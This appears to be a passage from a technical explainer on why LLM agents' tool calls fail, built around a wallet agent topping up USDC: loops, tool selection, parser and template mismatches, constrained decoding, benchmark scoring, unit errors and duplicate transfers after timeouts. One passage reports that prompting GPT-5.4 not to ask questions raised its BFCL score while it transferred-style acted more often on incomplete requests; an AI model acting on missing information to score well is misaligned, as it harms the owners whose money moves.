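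| 42 | Code | 100% | 4,677 | 3.6 s |
| 200 | Ordinary calls | 90% | 163,969 | 22.1 s |
| 200 | Code | 90% | 10,390 | 5.6 s |
| 2,000 | Ordinary calls | 0% | did not fit | did not fit |
| 2,000 | Code | 90% | 14,255 | 6.3 s |

With ten tasks and one random seed, the difference between 90% and 100% is a single task and means little. But the token savings are too large to dismiss, since with 200 tools the ordinary agent's context included about 47,000 tokens of schemas on every turn.

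The danger of code is that a mistaken assumption can run many times before the model sees any result. This program looks like a sensible way to restore the floor:

```
while get_balance("operating") < 100:
    transfer("reserve", "operating", 50)
```

If transfers take a minute to arrive, the balance is still 82 on the second pass, so the program sends another 50, and then another. Each transfer takes 51 from the reserve, including the fee. If the payment system deducts that amount immediately, nine transfers use 459 and leave 41, which is too little for a tenth. Once all nine arrive, the operating wallet holds 532. An agent choosing one call at a time could make the same mistake, but it would see the reply to the first transfer before deciding on the second.

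### Why an agent fails a task it can do

Because an agent samples its calls, it can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) uses this variation to separate reliability from capability. Its data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools for calendars, spreadsheets, online shops and other software. Of the 2,286 model-and-task pairs with three runs, 286 always succeeded, 1,485 always failed and 515 had mixed outcomes. The model and the task are the same within each pair, so differences in capability or difficulty cannot explain the mixed outcomes.

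Lee then asked whether the successful runs kept closer to a "canonical path". This is the unordered set of tools that more than half of the successful runs on a task used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the canonical set, divided by the number in either set. If the canonical set for the wallet is its four tools, a run that skips `get_transfer_status` scores 3/4, and a run that skips it and also searches the web scores 3/5. The score ignores arguments and repeated calls, so a run that takes money from the payroll wallet, or transfers it twice, can still score 1.

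In the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that this gap corresponds to a difference of 5.3 percentage points in the chance of success. The gap was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of a run and became clear only near the end. Off-path calls also came in clusters. One off-path call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

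In an extreme example, the model GLM-4.6 made the same first five choices in two runs of one task. One run finished successfully at the sixth step. The other switched to a different tool for fetching web pages, made 32 more off-path calls and never wrote the file the task required.

Lee concludes that leaving the path causes failure, but the study's design can't establish this. A model samples its calls at random, but nobody assigned adherence at random. Misreading a number halfway through, for example, might cause both the odd tool calls and the failure. Failure could also cause low adherence. An agent that is already failing may try unusual tools, and one that gets stuck may never reach the tools that successful runs use last, which lowers its adherence score. These explanations fit the late appearance of the gap at least as well as gradual drift does.

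The link between adherence and success is so far only a correlation, though it held up in six checks, including a control for run length. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved cause could explain both, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back to the path. Lee also calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs to get this figure, and it assumes that the new runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones did.

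The paper also argues that greater capability alone can't make agents reliable, though its data show that capability helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at least one run of every task it solved in another run, compared with 46.8% of such tasks for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Errors in state-changing calls

A second transfer doesn't affect Lee's adherence score, but it moves another 50 out of the reserve. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted state-changing calls separately from reads. They used τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop, and compared each run with a successful reference run. If the reference run has one state-changing call and four reads, and the agent makes two state-changing calls and six reads, it has one state-changing deviation and two read deviations. They then used a regression to estimate how much each additional deviation reduced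 the odds of success.

| Model | Airline, state-changing | Airline, read | Retail, state-changing | Retail, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of completing an airline task, which is odds of 4 to 1. One state-changing deviation multiplies those odds by 0.13, which lowers the chance to about 34%. One read deviation lowers the 80% only to about 79%. (The paper's abstract swaps the airline and retail figures.)

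Part of this difference is built into the scoring. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an extra booking usually means failure, while an extra lookup doesn't change the database. That is still a reasonable way to judge a wallet agent, whose owner also cares about the final balances. A more serious limitation is that the regression includes the number of calls but not their contents, so a single transfer of the wrong amount counts as no deviation. If the agent skips a read and then sends money twice, the regression attributes most of the estimated damage to the transfer, although the missing read caused it.

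State-changing calls made up only 14% to 18% of steps, so checking each one adds relatively little work. Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard, SABER, puts the relevant rules back into the context before each such call and asks the user to confirm it. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking scored 58.0% without SABER, 68.0% with only the reminders, 68.7% with only the confirmations and 78.7% with both. The gains were less consistent elsewhere, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 82.3% to 81.0% on the corrected retail tasks. For an unattended wallet, the reminders are more useful than the confirmations because nobody is present to confirm a call.

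### Repeated calls

One extra read does little harm, but an agent that keeps making the same read makes no progress. Chen and colleagues count a loop when an agent repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result. On CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history in the context. The model always chose its most likely token in these runs, so random sampling didn't cause the loops. With compaction, the loop rate rose to 57.3%. On tasks long enough to trigger compaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 33.1% without it to 61.9% with it.

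With compaction, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs that looped and 12% of those that didn't. Loops use up the step budget, but harder tasks may also produce more loops, so the difference doesn't measure the harm loops do.

Compaction can remove the record of past calls that discourages the model from repeating them. Summaries designed to list past actions don't solve the problem. They still led to loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, and in a quarter of all compacted runs, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

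The runtime can block exact repeats and return the earlier result with a warning. In Chen and colleagues' test, this cut the share of runs that executed a loop to 5.7%, but the model still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, and the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. Such a blocker would be dangerous for the wallet because it would return the six-hour-old balance of 132 for the second `get_balance(operating)` call and hide the fall to 92. The agent program OpenHands has a safer rule, which flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row, so a changed balance would break the sequence.

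DeLoop changes the model instead. It pairs each pointless repeat from the agent's own runs with the first later action that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer the later action. This lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its steps per task from 15.0 to 4.7, while its success rate stayed about the same. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the training also made Qwen3-8B check again less often when doing so was reasonable, 36.1% of the time instead of 51.7%.

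A lighter remedy is to interrupt the agent when it repeats itself. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing DNA-sequencing data, detects repeated calls and forces the model to write a summary. This stopped 12 of 14 loops, and a cap on calls stopped the other two. Many programs lack a reliable cap. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and described 68 failures, none of which had a strong limit on the repeated path. One program kept asking a model for a plan until it could parse the answer, with no limit on attempts.

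### Choosing from hundreds of tools

The wallet agent has four tools, but an agent connected to several MCP servers may have hundreds. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites performance losses of 7% to 85% as the number of tools grows. The number of tools isn't always the reason for a loss. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents did worse on tasks with more tools available, but those tasks were harder, since accuracy also tended to fall on them when agents had no MCP tools and worked only through the screen.

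*InData* (2025) avoided this problem by giving agents the same data-analysis questions twice, once with all 100 tools and once with only those in the verified solution. On easy questions, the small model xLAM-1B improved from 11.1% to 42.8% with the shorter list. Large models did better with all 100, perhaps because the extra tools gave them other ways to reach an answer.

Even strong models can benefit from a short list of tools when picking one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list varied with the request, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The difference was larger, 76.8% compared with 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but not ranked first.

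To shorten the list, a search program has to predict which tools the agent will need, which also gets harder as the number of tools grows. Every method tested in *ToolSearcher* (2026) selected tools less accurately as the library grew from 4,000 to 16,000. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the search step found 65% of the needed tools when there were 200 and 44% when there were 2,000. Limiting the agent's fallback attempts after a miss increased the number of tasks it passed at 2,000 tools from four of ten to nine, and reduced its average time from 223 seconds to 16.

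If a search misses the right tool, the agent can search again during the run. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gives it a tool for finding other tools. Another approach is to group tools by function and discard unrelated groups before choosing. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that this worked better than choosing from a flat list, and that the advantage grew with the number of tools.

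Missing a relevant tool in the search can matter even for a task as small as the wallet's. If the search returns `get_balance` and `transfer` but leaves out `get_transfer_status`, an agent waiting on T1 cannot make the right call. It can only check the balance, which doesn't establish T1's status, or send the money again.

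## How a tool call is written, parsed and executed

Several programs must handle the text of a call such as `transfer(reserve, operating, 50)` correctly before the payment system receives a request. They start from the schema that the developer wrote for the tool:

```json
{"name": "transfer",
 "description": "Move USDC between the owner's wallets",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
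     "from":   {"type": "string", "enum": ["reserve", "operating"]},
     "to":     {"type": "string", "enum": ["reserve", "operating"]},
     "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}},
   "required": ["from", "to", "amount"]}}
```

The `enum` fields list the permitted wallet names, and `required` lists the arguments a call must include. The schema doesn't specify the unit of `amount`.

A model reads one continuous run of tokens, so something has to flatten the schemas, the goal and the earlier messages into a single string. A chat template, a short script that comes with the model, does this. It also inserts special markers that show where each message begins and whose it is, ending with a marker that opens the model's own turn. The model then generates tokens, and if it makes a call, it puts markers around that too. A parser searches the output for these markers and converts the text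 between them into a name and arguments:

```json
{"id": "call_7", "name": "transfer",
 "arguments": {"from": "reserve", "to": "operating", "amount": 50}}
```

A validator compares this with the schema. The tool exists, all three arguments are present, both wallets are on the list, and 50 is an integer of at least 1, so the call passes. The runtime executes it and adds the reply to the context:

```json
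{"tool_call_id": "call_7",
 "content": "{\"status\": \"accepted\", \"transfer_id\": \"T1\"}"}
```

The identifier `call_7` links the result to the call, which matters when the model makes several calls in one output. T1 is the payment system's own identifier for the transfer. On the next cycle, the template turns the call and its result back into text, and the model continues from there.

### When the parser finds no call

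LlamaIndex is a toolkit for building agents. The sample loop in its documentation, *Low-Level LLM Execution*, exits as Codex does, as soon as the model responds without a tool call. If the wallet agent's model writes "I will now move 50 USDC from the reserve" but makes no call, the run ends without the transfer, leaving 82 in the wallet.

The same thing happens if the model writes a correct call in a form that the parser doesn't recognise. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, tested this on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, once with a template and parser that followed the general guidance for the Qwen2.5 family and once with a pair specific to the Coder model. On a category of simple Python functions, the model scored 0.00 with the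 general pair and 0.96 with the Coder-specific pair, with the same weights.

They then swapped the template and the parser separately and counted how many of 200 first requests yielded a call:

| | General template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| General parser | 0 | 0 |
| Coder parser | 0 | 196 |

Replacing only the template or only the parser did not help, because the template affects the format in which the model writes a call, and the parser must be able to read that format. With the general pair, 166 of the 200 outputs contained a JSON call that met the benchmark's criterion, but the server returned a normal response with an empty list of calls and reported no errors. A developer would see the same response if the model had not written a call.

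The mismatch can also hide differences between models. The server reported zero calls for all five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, even though outputs containing an apparent call rose from 0 in 100 for the smallest model to 80 in 100 for the largest. Repairing the interface doesn't guarantee better results. On 115 shop-assistant tasks, the repair raised executed calls from 0 to 636 but solved tasks only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

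Some calls are cut off before their closing bracket because the runtime limits how many tokens the model may generate in one output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured the effect of such limits on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. In a separate run with written reasoning switched on, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and had none left for an answer. An agent that reasons at length before acting can likewise reach its limit before it writes the call.

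A tool call cut off in the middle of a number is more dangerous than a missing call, because it may still run with the wrong value. Suppose `transfer` takes amounts in millionths of a USDC, and generation stops after the first four digits of `"amount": 50000000`. A strict parser rejects the fragment because its closing brackets are missing, but a lenient one adds them and produces a valid transfer of 0.005 USDC instead of 50. Servers usually report why generation ended, so the runtime can discard any call from an output that hit the token limit.

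### One model on several hosts

Anyone may host an open-weight model, and each host chooses its own software for templates and parsing. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, publishes a test of whether other hosts reproduce the behaviour of its own service. One version, documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays Moonshot's prompts on another host and compares the tool calls, and the reason each output ended, with Moonshot's baseline.

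vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Out of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service produced 1,286 valid calls to Kimi K2's tools and no invalid ones. vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

Most of the loss came from the absence of the marker that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed a template only the settings that the template explicitly declared, and Kimi's template did not declare the one that adds this marker. The prompt ended after the user's message, so the model continued in plain text. Another fault occurred when an earlier message was empty, because vLLM converted the empty text to a list and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.

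The model also sometimes wrote call identifiers such as `search:2` instead of `functions.search:2`, the format the parser expected. The parser then crashed and discarded an otherwise valid call. The Kimi team explained that the model can copy the shorter form from identifiers that another system left in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them, but developers who download the weights don't get that step.

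The results table shows 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts after the fixes, though the accompanying text gives 971. The remaining 318 attempts failed validation. Some called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time.

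Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announced an expanded verifier alongside the K2.6 model, reports a widespread gap between third-party hosts and the official service. It attributes many of the odd benchmark scores reported by users to wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. A mirrored copy of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for the K2 Thinking model from November 2025. Moonshot's two services made 1,958 and 1,984 valid calls, while the host Fireworks made 1,703. A call count alone can't show which host called tools at the right moments. The verifier also uses Moonshot's behaviour as the standard, so it can't detect mistakes that all hosts share.

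Moving to a cheaper host changes the agent, even if the model's name stays the same, so the wallet's owner needs to test the transfer tool again.

### How constrained decoding works

The Enforcer relies on constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a required format. At each step, the software works out the set A of tokens that could continue a valid call. If the model gives token v the probability p(v), the software draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities:

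p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over every u in A, if v is in A

p′(v) = 0 otherwise

Suppose the model has written `"from": "` and must now name a wallet. For simplicity, each name here is a single token.

| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted by the schema | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reserve` | 0.56 | yes | 0.80 |
| `operating` | 0.14 | yes | 0.20 |
| `payroll` | 0.20 | no | 0 |
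| `main` | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The permitted tokens' probabilities add up to 0.70, so `reserve` gets 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80 and `operating` gets 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. The agent can no longer name the payroll wallet. It can still produce a transfer from the operating wallet to itself, because this schema doesn't require the two wallets to differ.

The adjustment can also hide a problem. If the model had given 0.90 to `payroll`, 0.06 to `reserve`, 0.02 to `operating` and 0.02 to `main`, the permitted tokens would add up to only 0.08. The software would then choose `reserve` with probability 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. The log would show an ordinary transfer from the reserve, even though the model had given `payroll` a probability of 0.90. Without the constraint, the model would probably have chosen `payroll`, and the validator would have rejected the call and left a record to investigate.

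Constrained decoding guarantees that output fits the format unless generation hits the token limit before finishing, but it can reduce accuracy. On mathematics problems, Verma compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it during generation. Enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.1% to 93.9%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models might lose accuracy because they need to write out intermediate steps, which a rigid schema can force into fields that suit software better than reasoning. If that is right, a developer can avoid much of this loss by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the call that follows.

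The cost in speed is smaller. In Verma's tests, generation slowed by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.27.

### A valid call can still be the wrong one

Verma also tested constrained decoding on tool calls, using two BFCL categories. In one, the model should call a simple Python function. In the other, none of the available functions is relevant, so the model should make no call.

| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, constrained | Right call, free | Right call, constrained | Rightly made no call |
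|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral always produced valid calls without the constraint, so adding it changed nothing, and more than 40% of their calls were still wrong. The constraint raised Qwen's validity by 15.5 points but its correctness by only 5.5. As Verma notes, the smaller gain probably came from calls that were already right except for their form, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

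The last column matters for the wallet because an agent with an empty reserve should not attempt a transfer. Mistral called a function in more than half the cases where it should have called none, yet it scores nearly as well as Llama on the other measures. Verma excluded a fourth model because its score of 97.5% in this column came from a parser fault. The parser couldn't read the model's calls, so it counted them as correct decisions not to call.

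Constraining a small model to the listed tool names often improves its choice of tool but makes it worse at declining to call one when none fits. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found that this constraint raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. On another, which tests whether a model recognises that no tool fits, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%.

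Lee (2026) examined this trade-off in *Repair, Not Improvement* with 200 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair contained the same request and a list of ten tools, but only one list included a suitable tool. The constraint limited the answer to the ten names or "None", so the model could always decline. Lee tested three Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. Compared with free generation, the constraint reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. In all six, it led the model to choose a suitable tool more often.

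Lee looked at 698 refusals that the constraint had changed from wrong to right. In 545 of them, the model had previously given no readable answer, so the constraint had mostly repaired the form of the output. Lee also measured how much of the first token's probability the constraint removed. The harm done by the constraint rose steeply once this share passed about 0.48 (interval 0.32 to 0.52), but below that point the share didn't predict the harm. In the wallet example, the constraint removes 0.30 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. Lee tested very small models, and larger ones may decline more reliably, but any constraint on the wallet agent should still let it call `finish` or write a message.

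A badly placed constraint can prevent tool calls entirely. In a study by Li and colleagues, cited by Lee, a JSON schema blocked the bracket that opens a tool call, so the models could never make one.

For some models, though, blocking calls to invalid tools solves most of the problem. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 programming tasks and a single tool for running tests. In 22 of the tasks, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to be writing. Strict decoding cut these calls to zero and raised the number of tasks solved from 44 to 61.

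### What the function-calling benchmarks show

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the 2025 paper on the benchmark, describes function calling as essential for agents and hard to evaluate, partly because it is difficult to decide whether a call is valid. The current version of the benchmark, BFCL v4, covers both single requests and longer conversations.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 single requests sampled from BFCL v4. A model passed a request only if it made every required call with the right arguments. Each model took the test twice, once writing ordinary JSON calls and once writing a short Python script instead. Seven of the models appear below, with margins of error of about 4 to 6 points either way.

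| Model | JSON calls | Python script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% |

The best model failed about one request in seven with JSON calls. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, scored almost ten points below the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10.6 points when it wrote a script instead, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how it expresses calls rather than how well it understands requests. Writing scripts lowered GPT-4o's score because it wrote line breaks incorrectly and many of its scripts crashed.

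These figures may also miss errors in payment amounts, because Patel and colleagues remove punctuation from values before comparing them. If that includes the decimal point, their scorer would treat a transfer of 5.0 as identical to a transfer of 50.

Scores fall sharply in longer conversations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that one small model scored 88.0% on BFCL's curated single requests and 21.9% on its conversations. Such drops come partly from the difficulty of keeping track of a changing situation and partly from the scoring.

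*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) examined that scoring after GPT-5.4 got only 34.0% on the 800 conversations, behind much smaller open models. In half the conversations, the benchmark withholds a function or a piece of information on one turn, and the model is supposed to ask for it. The scorer skips that turn, so the model gets no credit for asking and no penalty on that turn for guessing. The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions. If the model asks again on a later turn where the scorer expects a call, it fails the whole conversation.

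The benchmark also contains complete versions of the same requests, so Liu and Han could check the decision directly. They found 223 pairs in which the missing information determined a state-changing call. GPT-5.4 attempted the call on 83.4% of the complete requests and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the highest of seven models, although it ranked sixth by official score on the same items. Qwen3.6-27B, which ranked first by official score, came fifth with an average of 77.1%. The averages are close, and the order among the top models is uncertain.

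Telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category. Its average on the paired requests barely changed, because the model acted more often on both the complete and the incomplete ones. Someone who chose a wallet agent by its BFCL conversation score could therefore end up with a model that transfers money when it should ask. Liu and Han also found 31 items with faulty answer keys.

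### Fifty USDC or fifty millionths

USDC has six decimal places, and software often counts it in base units of one millionth, so 50 USDC becomes 50,000,000. The `transfer` schema requires an integer of at least 1, so it accepts both 50 and 50,000,000, whichever unit the tool uses.

| Unit the tool expects | Model writes 50 | Model writes 50,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| USDC | sends 50 USDC | requests 50 million USDC |
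| Base units | sends 0.00005 USDC | sends 50 USDC |

The request for 50 million fails because the reserve holds only 500, and the agent receives an error that it can act on. The tiny transfer succeeds, and its status becomes "completed". The operating wallet now holds 82.00005 USDC, which `get_balance` might round to 82. If it does, the agent may retry the transfer. Ten attempts would move 0.0005 USDC and cost 10 USDC in fees, leaving 489.9995 in the reserve.

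The same error can occur when the model reads a tool's result. If `get_balance` returns 82,000,000 base units and the model compares that with a floor of 100 without converting the units, it will treat the balance as sufficient and call `finish`.

Constrained decoding can't prevent these errors, because every number involved is a valid integer. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows similar errors with other kinds of values. Its method guaranteed the right format, function name and argument types, and it repaired calls that had misspelled argument names or named a nonexistent tool. But some valid calls still failed on BFCL because the model had written a place name differently from the reference, chosen a permitted option other than the expected one, or left out an optional argument. The place-name failures may only reflect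 strict marking, but choosing the wrong permitted option is comparable to entering the wrong amount in a payment.

The developer can reduce the risk by naming the argument `amount_usdc` and using the same unit in every tool. Limiting the amount helps more. With 500 USDC in the reserve and a fee of 1, the largest possible transfer is 499. If no top-up needs to be smaller than 1 USDC, a tool that counts in USDC can accept 1 to 499, while one that counts in base units can accept 1,000,000 to 499,000,000. These ranges don't overlap, so the validator will reject any amount in the wrong unit, though it will still accept a wrong amount within the range, such as 450 instead of 45.

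### Several calls in one output

Most of the 14 models that Patel and colleagues tested could issue dozens of independent calls at once without missing one. Problems arise when the calls aren't independent. For example, the wallet agent might read a balance of 82 and then request two transfers of 50 in the same output. Or a timer and a low-balance alert might start separate runs, each of which reads 82 before the other has sent anything. Either transfer would be reasonable alone, but together they top up the wallet twice and incur an unnecessary second fee.

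Checking each call against the reserve doesn't always prevent overspending. Suppose the reserve holds 60 and two calls each transfer 50 with a fee of 1. Each call needs 51, so both pass if the runtime checks them before executing either, even though together they need 102. If the runtime executes them one at a time and checks the reserve before each, the first leaves 9 and the second fails the check.

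Runtimes don't always distinguish calls that only read data from calls that change state. In agent-core, a Python package for building agents, one setting makes the runtime start all the calls in an output at the same time, whether they read a balance or send money (*Source code for agent.execution.tool_loop*). It is safer to run the reads together and the state-changing calls one at a time, with a new balance reading before each. Separate runs also need a lock, so that only one of them at a time can read the balance and send money.

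The package also limits how many calls it executes from one output. Calls beyond the limit stay in the conversation without a result, so the model may later mistake an unsent transfer for a completed one. On the last permitted cycle, the runtime executes the model's calls but ends the run without giving the model the results. A transfer made on that cycle goes through, but the runtime returns a response that the model wrote before the transfer happened.

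### Errors that arrive as text

When a call fails, agent-core gives the model an error message in place of a normal result. For example, a call to an invented tool named `top_up` returns `Error: Unknown tool 'top_up'`. The runtime marks the result as an error internally but leaves that mark out of the message to the model, so the model has to recognize the error from the wording. This is usually possible when the message is plain, such as "insufficient funds". Returning the error also lets the model correct a mistake without ending the run. A developer can instead set agent-core to stop as soon as a tool raises an error.

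The internal mark isn't fully reliable either. The runtime sets it when the tool is unknown, times out or raises an error. If the payment tool catches its own failure and returns the text "Error: transfer rejected", agent-core records a successful call. A monitor that counts marked errors would miss the rejected transfer, even though the model could read the error in its context. If the call times out, the model receives `Error: Tool 'transfer' timed out`, which doesn't show whether the money moved.

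## What a tool reports and what actually happened

A timeout can cause a mismatch between the response (what the tool reports to the agent) and the effect (what the call changed in the world). *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a call as (a, r, S, S′): the action, the response, and the states of the world before and after. The effect is the change from S to S′. The paper calls a tool atomic if r always reflects that change accurately, so that every call either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Database engineers use "atomic" for an operation that happens completely or not at all. A transfer can be atomic in the database sense and still leave the agent unsure whether it happened, because the reply can get lost.

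A postcondition C(S′) is a test on the state of the world that is true only if the action had its full intended effect. Someone has to write one for each kind of action. For the wallet, a better test than checking balances is whether the payment system's records show exactly one completed transfer of 50 for this top-up. This requires some way to tell which top-up a record belongs to. The balance test "the operating wallet holds at least 100" is still true if the agent has sent the money twice. "The operating wallet holds 132 and the reserve 449" catches the second transfer, but it becomes false if a bill of 40 clears in the meantime.

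Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues study four faults that separate the response from the effect or make an earlier reading obsolete:

| Fault | What happens | Example in the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The tool starts or completes the action, but no reply arrives in time | 50 arrives, and the agent sees a timeout |
| Delayed visibility | The action takes effect, but readings show the old state for a while | 50 arrives, and `get_balance` still returns 82 |
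| Partial success | Only part of the action takes effect, sometimes with a normal reply | The reserve loses 51, and the operating wallet receives nothing |
| Stale conflict | Something else changes the state after the agent's last reading, and the action fails | Another program takes 480 from the reserve, so the transfer fails |

A stale conflict is the easiest to handle if it produces a clear error, since the agent can read the balances again. It is more dangerous when the tool doesn't detect the conflict, as when two separate runs both act on a reading of 82.

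Agents are much better at noticing explicit errors than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL and ran them with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so part of the 58.8% probably had nothing to do with the wrong value. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference. The wrong values included numbers shifted by 20% to 60%. If `get_balance` returned 120 instead of 82, a 46% shift, the wallet agent would see no reason to act.

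### The double top-up

Suppose the agent's first transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost:

| Step | Agent sees | Operating wallet | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | balance of 82 | 82 | 500 |
| `transfer(reserve, operating, 50)` | timeout | 132 | 449 |
| Same call again | accepted, identifier T2 | 182 | 398 |

The mistake costs a fee of 1 and leaves 50 in the wrong place. Sending the 50 back incurs another fee, so the reserve ends at 447 instead of 449. If the payment had gone to a supplier, the agent might not have been able to get it back.

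The lost reply contained the identifier T1, which `get_transfer_status` requires, so the agent can't look up the transfer. It can only read the balances. A reading of 132 would suggest that the transfer arrived. A reading of 82 could mean that the request never reached the payment system, that it is still on its way, or that it succeeded but isn't visible yet.

### Submitted, pending and confirmed transfers

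USDC moves on blockchains, which are ledgers that a network of computers keeps in agreement. To make a transfer, the owner's software signs a transaction and submits it to one of these computers. The reply shows only that this computer accepted the request. The transaction is pending until the network adds it to a block, which is a batch of new ledger entries. A transaction with a low fee may stay pending for a long time, and the network may drop it.

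If a transaction is in a block and did not fail during execution, the tokens have moved. Failed transactions can also appear in blocks and still cost a fee, so software has to check whether the transaction succeeded as well as whether it is in a block. The network occasionally replaces a very recent block, so well-designed software waits for further blocks, or until the network marks the block as final, before it treats a transfer as confirmed. In the running example, "accepted" corresponds to submitted and "completed" to confirmed.

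Blockchains also offer some protection against duplicates. Software can usually work out a transaction's identifier from the signed transaction before sending it, so it can still have the identifier if the reply is lost. On Ethereum, each transaction from an account has a sequence number, and the network executes only one transaction per number. A retry with the same number can replace the original, but they can't both execute. An ordinary Solana transaction refers to a recent block and can never take effect if it hasn't done so within about 150 more blocks, which usually takes a minute or two.

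The wallet agent benefits from these features only if its `transfer` tool uses them. A tool that builds a new transaction for every call will send the money twice on either network.

### An experiment with checking before retrying

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose verify-before-retry, which puts a wrapper, a small program, between the model and the tool. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits, then runs a verifier that reads the state and returns the postcondition as true, false or unknown. The wrapper sends the call again only if the postcondition is false.

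They tested it in a simulator with two tasks. In the customer task, the agent creates a customer record, marks it active and sends exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it updates a row, creates a matching record and marks it as recorded. The probabilities of the four faults, in the order of the table above, were 5%, 5%, 3% and 2% at the low fault level; 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% at the medium level; and 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% at the high level. One small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, did each task 25 times at each fault level, with and without the wrapper, making 300 runs in total. Both versions allowed one retry per call.

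| Task and fault level | Success without | Success with | Duplicates without | Duplicates with | p-value for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
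| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

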